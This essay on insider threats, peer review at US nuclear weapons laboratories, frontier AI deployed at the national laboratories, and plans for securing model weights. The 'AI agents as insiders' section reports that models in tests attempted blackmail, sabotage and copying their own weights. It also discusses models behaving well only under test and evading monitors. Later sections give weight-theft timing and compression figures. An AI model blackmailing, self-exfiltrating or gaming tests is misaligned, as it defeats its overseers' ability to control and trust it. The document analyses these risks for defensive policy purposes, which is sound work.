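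Managers often believe that serious insider problems happen elsewhere. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security staff strengthened her protection against outsiders. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would look like discrimination. Two of her Sikh guards then shot her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for political reasons. That conclusion is uncomfortable because the officials wanted to move the guards for their religion, and nearly all of them were presumably loyal.

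People also trust background checks too much. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers, but in 2004 thieves held the families of two managers hostage, forced both managers to help, and took £26 million. Such coercion defeats both a background check and a two-person rule. Conspiracies between insiders made up about a tenth of the crimes in one database, yet nobody in a survey of nuclear security experts rated such a conspiracy as highly credible.

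Colleagues and supervisors can also miss obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, and the FBI had seen his emails to a known extremist. His official reviews stayed positive, partly because removing an officer was slow and difficult and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. Two FBI-led task forces each thought the other was following his emails. In November 2009 he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas.

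A study of computer sabotage by insiders found that 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. This figure needs the same care as a polygraph result, because it does not include the harmless employees who also worried somebody, and most offices probably have many of them. Warning signs are therefore much more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for deciding whom to dismiss. In the same study, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute, so managers at least know when to pay attention. Bunn and Sagan recommend fair complaint procedures and better treatment by bosses, which cost little and are worth having anyway.

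Insiders also learn how the safeguards work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. In an AI project, the engineers who maintain the monitoring system would have a similar advantage, so somebody outside their team should monitor them. Individual security devices also deserve less trust than they usually get. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated every one with materials from a hardware shop, in about five minutes on average.

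Staff bend rules that slow them down, and Bunn and Sagan cite one estimate that at least 30 per cent of a large organisation's security rules are pointless or harmful. Some dangerous insiders mean no harm to their country, so loyalty tests will miss them. An organisation should also plan for when its safeguards fail.

Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases are evidence of how safeguards can fail but not of how often they do.

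### Nationality as a test of trust

Foreign governments can also recruit scientists openly, with jobs and research money. In 2020 a Los Alamos scientist, Turab Lookman, pleaded guilty to lying to a counter-intelligence officer about his dealings with Thousand Talents, a Chinese state programme that recruits researchers working abroad. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

Congress has responded with limits based on citizenship. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver. The rule is simple to enforce and doesn't require officials to guess at a visitor's motives. But secret work already required a clearance, which foreign citizens can rarely get, so the ban mostly affects visits and unclassified research. It would not have stopped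 Lee, who was an American citizen, or Fuchs, who came with the British mission.

The ban would do much more harm to an AI project, because a large share of top AI researchers come from China. Some have become American citizens, so the ban would not apply to them. Others could not join a project that followed the weapons laboratories' rules, but AI companies could still hire them. The project would lose their skills, and their knowledge of how to train models would remain outside its security controls.

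Those who did qualify might still face more suspicion than their colleagues. A polygraph would be a poor way to clear them, because the National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react to the test as liars would. A project could make screening matter less by deciding access job by job, since citizenship is much less important for people who can use a model without access to its weights. Many alignment researchers need that access, so recruiting them would still conflict with screening them.

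### AI agents as insiders

AI systems that act on their own inside a secure network also have authorised access that they can misuse. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose that the government treat such systems as insiders. The Defense Department already runs AI models on classified networks. Federal policy defines an insider threat as harm done with authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", so officials would not have to decide whether a model has intentions. But most existing rules refer to a person, so they may not cover AI.

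In research tests, models have attempted blackmail, sabotage and copying their own weights to another machine. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in a test built to provoke it does not show what a model will do in ordinary use. They recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its intended use, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm the model can do if it gets past both.

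Several personnel methods also work well for AI agents. A project can restrict an agent to the files its task requires, record everything it does and cut off its access at the first sign of trouble. Suspending an agent is easier than suspending a person because no career is at stake. The Human Reliability Program's rule of looking for a physical control first applies directly, because a project doesn't need to trust an agent as much if the agent cannot reach the weights.

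Other methods have no real equivalent for an AI model. A model has no past employers to interview, and the threat of prison gives it no known reason to behave. A yearly review would be far too slow, because developers may replace a model several times a year and each version could behave differently. The two-person rule would also need to change, because two copies of one model share the same weights and probably the same faults. Having one approve the other's work is closer to asking the same person twice, so a human or a quite different model would make a better second check.

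AI differs from human staff most in how thoroughly engineers can test it. They can put a model through ten thousand staged temptations, which nobody could do with an employee, and count how often it fails. They can also plant known misbehaviour to measure how much a monitor misses, which the polygraph's defenders have never been able to do with real spies. But because misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can still far outnumber real ones. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, staff will have about a thousand false alarms to examine every day. A model that can tell a test from real work might also behave well only in the test, so even a model with a clean test record needs limits on what it can access.

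Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. That is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whether a person or a model sent it. It is less accurate about prevention, because much of personnel security depends on a person's history, fears and attachments.

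## How the weapons laboratories check each other's judgment

A weapons scientist who has been vetted as loyal and sober can still be wrong about a warhead. Until 1992 the laboratories could settle many disagreements with a nuclear test. The United States carried out 1,032 of them before it stopped, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Since then the laboratories have relied on computer simulations, records of the old tests, and experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Their directors must still report every year on whether the weapons work, and some possible answers would be expensive or embarrassing.

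### Why there are two design laboratories

After the first Soviet test in 1949, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller pressed for a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee of nine scientists advised against it on technical and moral grounds, but President Truman ordered a crash programme, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Ernest Lawrence in the Cold War*. Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little and campaigned for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to protect Los Alamos, resisted until Teller won over Congress and the Defense Department. Livermore opened in September 1952. Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device two months later, so Teller's complaint looks weak in hindsight.

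A better reason for a second laboratory was that its scientists would make different mistakes. Livermore set out to design weapons unlike those of Los Alamos. Paul Peercy testified that Livermore's first three tests failed and that the laboratories reviewed each other's work much more after that (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016). During the Cold War the two held more than 50 formal design competitions, which helped make warheads small enough for submarine missiles. Each also had people who could find flaws in the other's ideas. When Livermore researchers were developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, Los Alamos showed that the concept would not work.

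The obvious objection is cost. Livermore's operating and equipment costs were about $3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), although much of that pays for work other than checking Los Alamos. Critics also blame the rivalry for feeding the arms race, as Markoff (2011) reported in the newspaper article *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*.

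Paying for two laboratories is worthwhile only if their methods stay different. If each would miss a certain flaw one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same faulty computer program, the second review adds almost nothing.

Los Alamos and Livermore use different simulation programs and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. Peercy, who co-chaired the 2015 study, told the House committee that the two laboratories' models "give different answers. So the question is, which one is right?" Scientists can't settle that with a nuclear test, so they have to work out why the models disagree, and they often learn something about the warhead in the process. But staff move between the laboratories, and DOE has encouraged the two to share simulation programs, so some observers told the National Academies that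 they feared for the laboratories' independence.

### What the directors must report

*Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type of warhead every year, to the extent that they are directly responsible for it. The head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, makes a separate assessment. In December 2025 Congress moved this law from section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of title 10 and kept its requirements.

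Each director must report whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, which test and why no alternative would work. The director must also report whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate and describe anything that harms the director's ability to judge the weapons. A director can therefore use the report to complain officially about a cancelled experiment or missing data.

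| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Directors and the head of Strategic Command | Report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments |
| 1 February | Both Secretaries | Send the President every report "without change", with their own conclusions and any comments |
| 15 March | The President | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |
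| 30 March | Directors and the head of Strategic Command | Brief the defence committees themselves if the President has not forwarded the reports |

The Secretaries can disagree with a director but cannot rewrite the report. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, Congress added the final step in 2013. As a result, a President can no longer keep bad news from the committees by holding the reports back. The President and Congress receive the reports only in classified form, so the public cannot tell how often a director has raised a serious problem.

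Each director must also use a red team of experts, including some from each of the other two weapons laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The red team reports to the director, whose annual report includes a "concise summary" and discussion of its findings. The rule against changes therefore protects the director's words but not the red team's. A director could play down a criticism in the summary, although the experts from the other two laboratories would know what they had written.

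The NNSA Administrator may go further and set up "dual validation teams", an option Congress added in 2009. On these teams, scientists from the other design laboratory do their own calculations and experiments on a warhead. Another section of the U.S. Code requires NNSA to plan for every weapons laboratory to have full access to all weapons data for peer review, a deliberate exception to compartmentation.

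### What reviewers have caught

Most of the checking happens outside the annual report. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons reviews a year, and about half are entirely internal. Since 2008 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have each also had a team at the other laboratory examine questions the director chooses. The team uses its own models and reports straight to that director. No funding depends on the result, and current and former directors told the National Academies' committee that the process works because neither side wins or loses.

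The laboratories had a much worse experience when they competed to design the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting that included NNSA and Defense Department staff. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found deep resentment years later. Their committee recommended that scientists have a chance to answer technical criticism among themselves before anyone presents the results to outsiders.

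Outside reviewers have found errors that insiders missed. Sandia's reviewers overlooked a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's arming system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, spotted it.

The National Academies committee could name few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and it found no clear case in which reviewers had missed a problem. It thought much of the benefit came earlier, when designers preparing for a review noticed their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the lack of known misses is weak evidence that reviewers catch most problems, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that both laboratories overlooked could stay hidden for decades.

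### JASON and the directors' research money

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who advise the government and can study secret data. It works through the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Its members were already studying how warheads age by 1998, when *Signatures of Aging* (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues) reported on the subject. Most members have careers elsewhere, so they risk less than a laboratory employee would by giving an unwelcome answer.

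A laboratory director can also pay for research that no programme office has requested. The U.S. Code requires DOE to set aside 5 to 7 per cent of each weapons laboratory's national security funds for creative research that the director selects. In fiscal year 2025 the three laboratories spent $669 million on 1,226 such projects, which was between 5.5 and 5.9 per cent of each laboratory's costs.

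The fund is meant to keep the laboratories scientifically lively and attract good staff, but a director can also use it to investigate a doubt that officials in Washington would rather leave alone. DOE must agree to each project before work starts, so it could still block one. The fund is also less useful to a scientist who thinks the director is wrong. Spending figures cannot show how often directors have used it to test an official view.

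### How long plutonium lasts

The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains why the age of a warhead's plutonium core, or pit, matters. The pit is part of the weapon's first stage, the primary, and if the primary releases too little energy, the much larger fusion stage fails completely. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, which partly repairs itself.

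JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. Margin is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and scientists compare it with the uncertainty in their calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 10, the uncertainty is 4, and ageing reduces the margin by 0.05 a year. The margin will equal the uncertainty after (10 − 4) / 0.05 = 120 years. If the uncertainty is 6, this takes only 80 years, although the plutonium ages at the same rate. A short lifetime estimate can therefore mean that the metal is deteriorating or that scientists do not understand the warhead well enough.

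In the early 2000s the laboratories thought pits would last at least 45 to 60 years, and the government was proposing a new factory to make them. Martz and Schwartz (2003) pointed out in *Plutonium* that the estimated minimum lifetime was a key variable in the factory's size and schedule. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for an independent review, which Congress then required. JASON began the review in 2004 and held its last briefings with laboratory scientists in June 2006, two months before the laboratories' own report was due.

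The laboratories concluded that most pits in most weapons would last at least 85 years, as NNSA announced that November. JASON found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that there were clear ways to deal with the shorter minimum lifetimes of the rest. The American Physical Society reported in 2007 that this finding had cast doubt on the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme Congress later cancelled.

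But in 2018 NNSA adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, and Congress required that capacity by law in 2019. JASON returned to pit ageing that year with a short letter, because the study the Senate had requested was too large for one summer. In the letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, JASON reported no impending problem but criticized the laboratories for not giving ageing research enough priority. It also urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible".

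*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials later used the letter to help justify the plan. The letter could not have prompted a decision made the year before, and it did not propose a number of pits.

A fuller JASON study followed in March 2026. It found that some effects of ageing had appeared since 2010, but that the plutonium seemed to be "aging slowly" and the changes gave no reason to doubt present performance. JASON still wanted the government to be able to make pits in case ageing caused trouble later. Both sides can therefore cite the study, though it better supports those who want to build slowly. The Savannah River factory alone has a provisional cost estimate of $25 billion. The U.S. Code's *Certification of Completion of Milestones with Respect to Plutonium Pit Aging* now requires NNSA to have an advisory committee review the ageing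 research every two years until the end of 2030.

The technical checking worked fairly well here. Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about how much ageing mattered, until someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a method that both laboratories adopted. The checking had much less effect on policy. Officials cited ageing when the findings supported making new pits, and they kept to their plan even when the findings did not support it.

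### Where the checks are weak

NNSA sponsored the 2015 study of peer review, and the committee addressed its recommendations only to NNSA. Representative Jim Cooper complained that the committee had ignored how other countries might react to new warhead prototypes. Some of the study's reviewers did not fully support its conclusions. Cooper asked to see their comments, but the National Academies keep them confidential.

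The reviewers also come from a small community. The committee included Michael Anastasio, a former director of both Los Alamos and Livermore. Two scientists who sent Congress dissenting comments, Richard Garwin and Roy Schwitters, had both contributed to JASON's 1998 report on ageing. The system has room for disagreement, but mostly among people who have known the subject, and probably each other, for years. Some brilliant scientists refuse to work on nuclear weapons at all, as Cooper pointed out, so their objections seldom reach a review panel.

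The laboratories would benefit from finding that plutonium pits wear out quickly, because Los Alamos would get production work and both design laboratories would have a reason to develop new warheads. In 2006 they instead reported that pits last longer than previously estimated, which is good evidence of honesty. They may have found it easier to report this honestly because they knew JASON was checking their work.

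Officials can use secrecy to avoid an argument as well as to protect weapon designs. NNSA first released JASON's unclassified 2026 summary in July with the entire text blacked out, citing an exemption that covers internal deliberations. It released a readable version three weeks later but still withholds the full report. DOE also has not published an internal review of pit production that was due in December 2025, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico has sued to obtain it.

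### What an alignment team could use

The annual assessment would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. A named person would state in writing whether a model is safe enough for the next step and list anything that kept the team from learning more, such as too little computing time. Senior officials could add comments but not edit the text. An AI project should improve on the nuclear law by sending the red team's full report along with the director's. Because a model can change far more in a year than plutonium does, the project would also need a report before each major training run or new use.

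A second alignment team would be harder to arrange. It would need full access to the weights and training records, which would increase the number of people who could steal them. Both teams could work on the same guarded machines, but they would need different tests and software. If both teams used the same tool to study a model's internal workings, a model that evaded the tool would deceive them both.

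Money reserved for research would help only if it came with computing power. The project could set aside a fixed share of its machines for alignment work, and someone who is not responsible for the launch date should decide how to use that share.

Weapons scientists can check their programs against the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests, but alignment researchers have no comparable record of advanced models whose true aims were later established. Models with deliberately planted misbehaviour are only a partial substitute, because a fault that arises by accident may look quite different. Agreement between two alignment teams would therefore deserve less confidence than agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore.

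## Frontier AI models at the national laboratories in 2025 and 2026

The laboratories that assess warheads without nuclear tests now have a commercial AI model to help them. In May 2025, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases to be installed on the Venado supercomputer, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

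### A company's model on a classified machine

OpenAI had announced the agreement in January. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to put a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, on Venado, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. The company therefore kept some say over how the laboratories use the model, but it did not specify whether it could veto a use.

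OpenAI also did not state who owns the copy at Los Alamos. It most likely licensed the model and kept ownership, as software companies normally do. That arrangement would become awkward if the laboratories trained the model further on results from nuclear tests. The new weights might then contain both Restricted Data and OpenAI's trade secrets, in which case OpenAI could not take them back to its offices and the government could not freely share them.

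Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by the end of August 2025. The planned work included studies of plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats. Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they do not need access to the weights. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." That dependence could make it hard to switch the model off if someone found a fault in it.

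Venado's move to the classified network cut off unclassified projects that had been using it. This is a large part of why Los Alamos planned two more AI machines for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has published less about what came after o3. A year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased. By late 2026, o3 was far behind the best commercial models. A machine with no internet connection cannot download a replacement, so someone has to carry in each new version and each safety fix.

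Sandia set up its own separate copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud, where staff can ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Los Alamos National Laboratory also develops its own scientific models. A researcher there described the hoped-for combination of these models with AI agents as "a ChatGPT for science", the laboratory reported in 2025. Such models are tools for particular fields and do not compete with the general models that companies sell.

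### The Genesis Mission

The largest AI programme at the laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in late 2025. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, and is directed by Darío Gil, the under secretary for science at the Department of Energy. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data.

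Congress had already set aside money for similar work in the 2025 budget act, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. DOE has since announced more funding, most recently the awards described in Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
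| 2025 budget act | $150 million through 2026 | Laboratories and companies to build "transformational" AI models |
| Late 2025 | $320 million | DOE's initial Genesis programme |
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Commitments from Genesis partners |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Second-phase Genesis project awards |

Some of these sums may overlap, and the partners' commitments are not federal spending. The initial $320 million is about one three-hundredth of what a year of the Manhattan Project would cost today if it took the same share of national output.

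Genesis mainly applies AI to research, though it includes some model-building. DOE launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, and the budget act calls for "self-improving" models, which would learn from laboratory results and then help design the next experiments. But the mission's goals are discoveries in energy, science and national security, and companies still build the most capable general models. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

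DOE's public overview of the mission describes what the platform will connect but not how the department will protect it. CSIS had recommended rules for an earlier proposal, the American Science Cloud, which would make laboratory data easier for companies and universities to use. Partners would have to pass strict approval and identity checks, and the most sensitive data would never leave the laboratories. The same rules would suit Genesis, where a data set that is harmless on its own may become sensitive when combined with others.

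### What Los Alamos would like to build

Los Alamos National Laboratory has larger ambitions. Its fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including weapons test data, to "build frontier-class AI models for defense and research". Los Alamos lists a government affairs contact on the sheet and asks for "sustained investment" without giving a cost or a date, so the sheet is best read as a bid for funding. A director of the laboratory's AI office had earlier told its magazine that he once would not have backed government spending on AI at the present scale, but that the evidence for it had become "overwhelming" (Los Alamos National Laboratory).

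The nuclear test data are unique, but they come from about a thousand explosions, while a general model learns from a large share of everything people have written. The data could make a good model much better at weapons physics, but they are not enough to train one from scratch. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips, far fewer than companies use to train frontier models. Los Alamos would probably have to start from a company's weights and train them further, which would again raise the question of who owns the result.

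A laboratory that built such models would also need staff who worry about how they might go wrong. Vox found the researchers relaxed about the risk of AI catastrophes. Geoff Fairchild, the AI office's deputy director, said, "We don't talk about it." That attitude is understandable among people who use a finished model as a research tool, but it would be a poor starting point for a team training a model more capable than any yet tested.

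### A secret test and a voluntary window

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a way to examine companies' models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the process. The National Security Agency (NSA), the code-breaking and signals intelligence service, leads work on a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

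Developers may refuse to take part. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The agencies had until 1 August to settle the details. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), reports that White House officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that it contains requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk.

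The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme would miss dangerous models if large developers stayed out, if the definition was too narrow or if 30 days was too short. The order also provided no new funding. Collecting details of unreleased models in federal systems would give hackers another place to look for them.

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. Outsiders with security clearances could check the test without publishing it, as JASON does with plutonium work. Keeping the threshold secret has some justification, because publishing it would show attackers which abilities worry the government and let a developer tune a model to score just below it.

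The Federation proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres, including one run by MITRE, the organisation through which JASON works. The centres take no money from AI developers, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centres depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from a company, but would find it harder to tell the NSA that its benchmark was bad. It would help if they had a right to send their findings to Congress, as the directors of the weapons laboratories do.

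The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger, a model's skill with computer systems, and does not test whether the model deceives its users or resists correction. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a wider shift in federal policy from making AI behave as intended to protecting it from attack. The process would give little help to an alignment researcher whose worrying result did not involve hacking.

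### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means that companies police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

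Basu lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. But Microsoft, Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not sign, according to a report that Stan (2026) links to in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so it is unclear whether Meta signed.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October, takes its name from that order. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*,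 2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to alignment. According to Stan, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

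Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". The missing disks at Los Alamos suggest that punishing late reports is wiser than punishing every incident. But there are no new rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

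### Whether the laboratories make models safer from theft

One argument for AI companies working with the laboratories is that the laboratories have cleared staff, guarded buildings and networks cut off from the internet. OpenAI has reported break-ins aimed at details of its model designs, and FBI officials warn that China is trying to steal from American AI firms, according to CSIS. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centres by sharing information, testing jointly and giving technical support. Companies could therefore get some of the government's expertise without moving their models to a laboratory.

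CSIS also suggests that partnerships may deter thieves, because officials might mistake an intrusion aimed at a company's model for spying on nuclear systems and retaliate much more strongly. A foreign state would have to consider that risk. This is not very reassuring, since foreign services spied on the weapons laboratories for decades despite the nuclear secrets there, and retaliation based on a misunderstanding would be dangerous for both sides.

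According to the same analysis, partnerships create openings for theft. Secret weapons systems run on closed networks, but companies and laboratories often prepare data, train models and collaborate on more open ones. A thief can therefore attack the least careful partner without touching a weapons network. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has reached valuable data this way, using stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts.

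The isolated network at Los Alamos protected weapons data much more than it protected o3. OpenAI continued to serve the model to the public from ordinary data centres, so thieves could try to steal the weights there, and the Los Alamos copy gave them one more target. An isolated network would protect weights from theft only if every copy stayed on such networks, as might happen in a government-run AI project that never released its models.

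A closed network also needs good internal controls, since Wen Ho Lee copied his files from one. An AI model that can search secret files would make loose access rules more dangerous, because a curious employee would no longer need to know where to look.

### How close this comes to state control

None of these arrangements gives the government control over what a company trains. At Los Alamos, the government uses a finished model that OpenAI chose to supply. Under the June order it can ask to see a model, and under the accord it relies on companies to keep their commitments. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

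The government came closest to control when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, a case the Congressional Research Service mentions briefly. Officials decided who could use a company's model, which is half of what would turn close supervision into a state AI project. They did not decide what Anthropic trained next or take charge of its weights.

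## Designs for securing model weights in a state AI project

A government securing a frontier model's weights could use several published plans, but no building yet meets the highest security level, SL5. RAND's 2024 report lists the measures it expects each level to need. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that draws on security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government, has written a first draft of a standard for SL5 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. The newest plan, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), ranks priorities and reflects consultations with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research.

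The agreement among these plans is weaker evidence than it seems. Sella Nevo led RAND's report, wrote the sprint proposal and is a senior author of the July list. Three of that list's other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the advice. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the list for bias.

### A sealed network

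Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network but can join several buildings through encrypted links. Each copy of the weights sits in a "weight enclave" on this network, and each enclave occupies a single building. Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and running the model take place in an enclave. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so nobody can write a new program and run it immediately. Experiments that do not need the weights run on the wider network. The rooms follow government standards for top-secret work. They have no windows or wireless devices, and they are shielded against radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing.

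An air gap would have blocked the route Wen Ho Lee used to move weapons files to the open network at Los Alamos. It would not have prevented him from making his tenth tape on the secure machine, or stopped someone from copying secret documents to the memory stick that police found in 2006. RAND's rule is useful against this kind of copying because it requires staff to physically remove or disable USB ports and similar connections, instead of switching them off in software.

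RAND also recommends inspecting devices on the isolated network about once a week and allowing no exceptions to the security rules, even when the system is down. The Y-12 plant kept working for about six months with a broken camera on its fence, partly because the fault did not inconvenience anyone who could order a repair. Engineers can design equipment to "fail closed", so that a broken encryptor cuts the link it protects. Losing the link makes the repair urgent but also stops work, and Thiergart and colleagues have not determined how much spare equipment a site would need.

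### Outputs without weights

An interface that gives staff a model's answers but not its weights is harder to design safely than it sounds. RAND points out that even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all.

RAND prefers a sealed hardware module. Companies already use such modules to protect cryptographic keys, which the device can use but never releases. A version for AI would hold, run and fine-tune the model, with no means of sending the weights out. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still ranked developing one eighth among their priorities.

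Confidential computing, their fourth priority, is closer to use. It keeps data encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. But Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial designs do not claim they withstand physical attack. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a project would have to press its suppliers for them long before it needed them.

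A sealed module would probably have done more to stop Lee than any other single measure, because it would have let him run simulations but not copy the programs and data files behind them. However, the programs he took related to his own work, and people who develop a system usually need deeper access than people who use it.

RAND also suggests capping the number of people with each kind of access to the weights. From SL3 upwards, the caps are 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, should have to approve each full copy. These caps give auditors fixed numbers to check, which Los Alamos lacked when its inventory included disks that had never existed.

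### How long a copy takes

Suppose the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. A fast data-centre link carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, so a thief could copy the weights in 160 seconds. If the only outgoing connection can physically carry no more than 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 200 days.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can work decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that stealing as little as a quarter of some models might be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, rounding shrinks a 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 125 gigabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression designed for theft can greatly shorten the copying time.

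| Route | Full file, 2 terabytes | Reduced file, 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100-gigabit link | 160 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Pocket drive writing 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |
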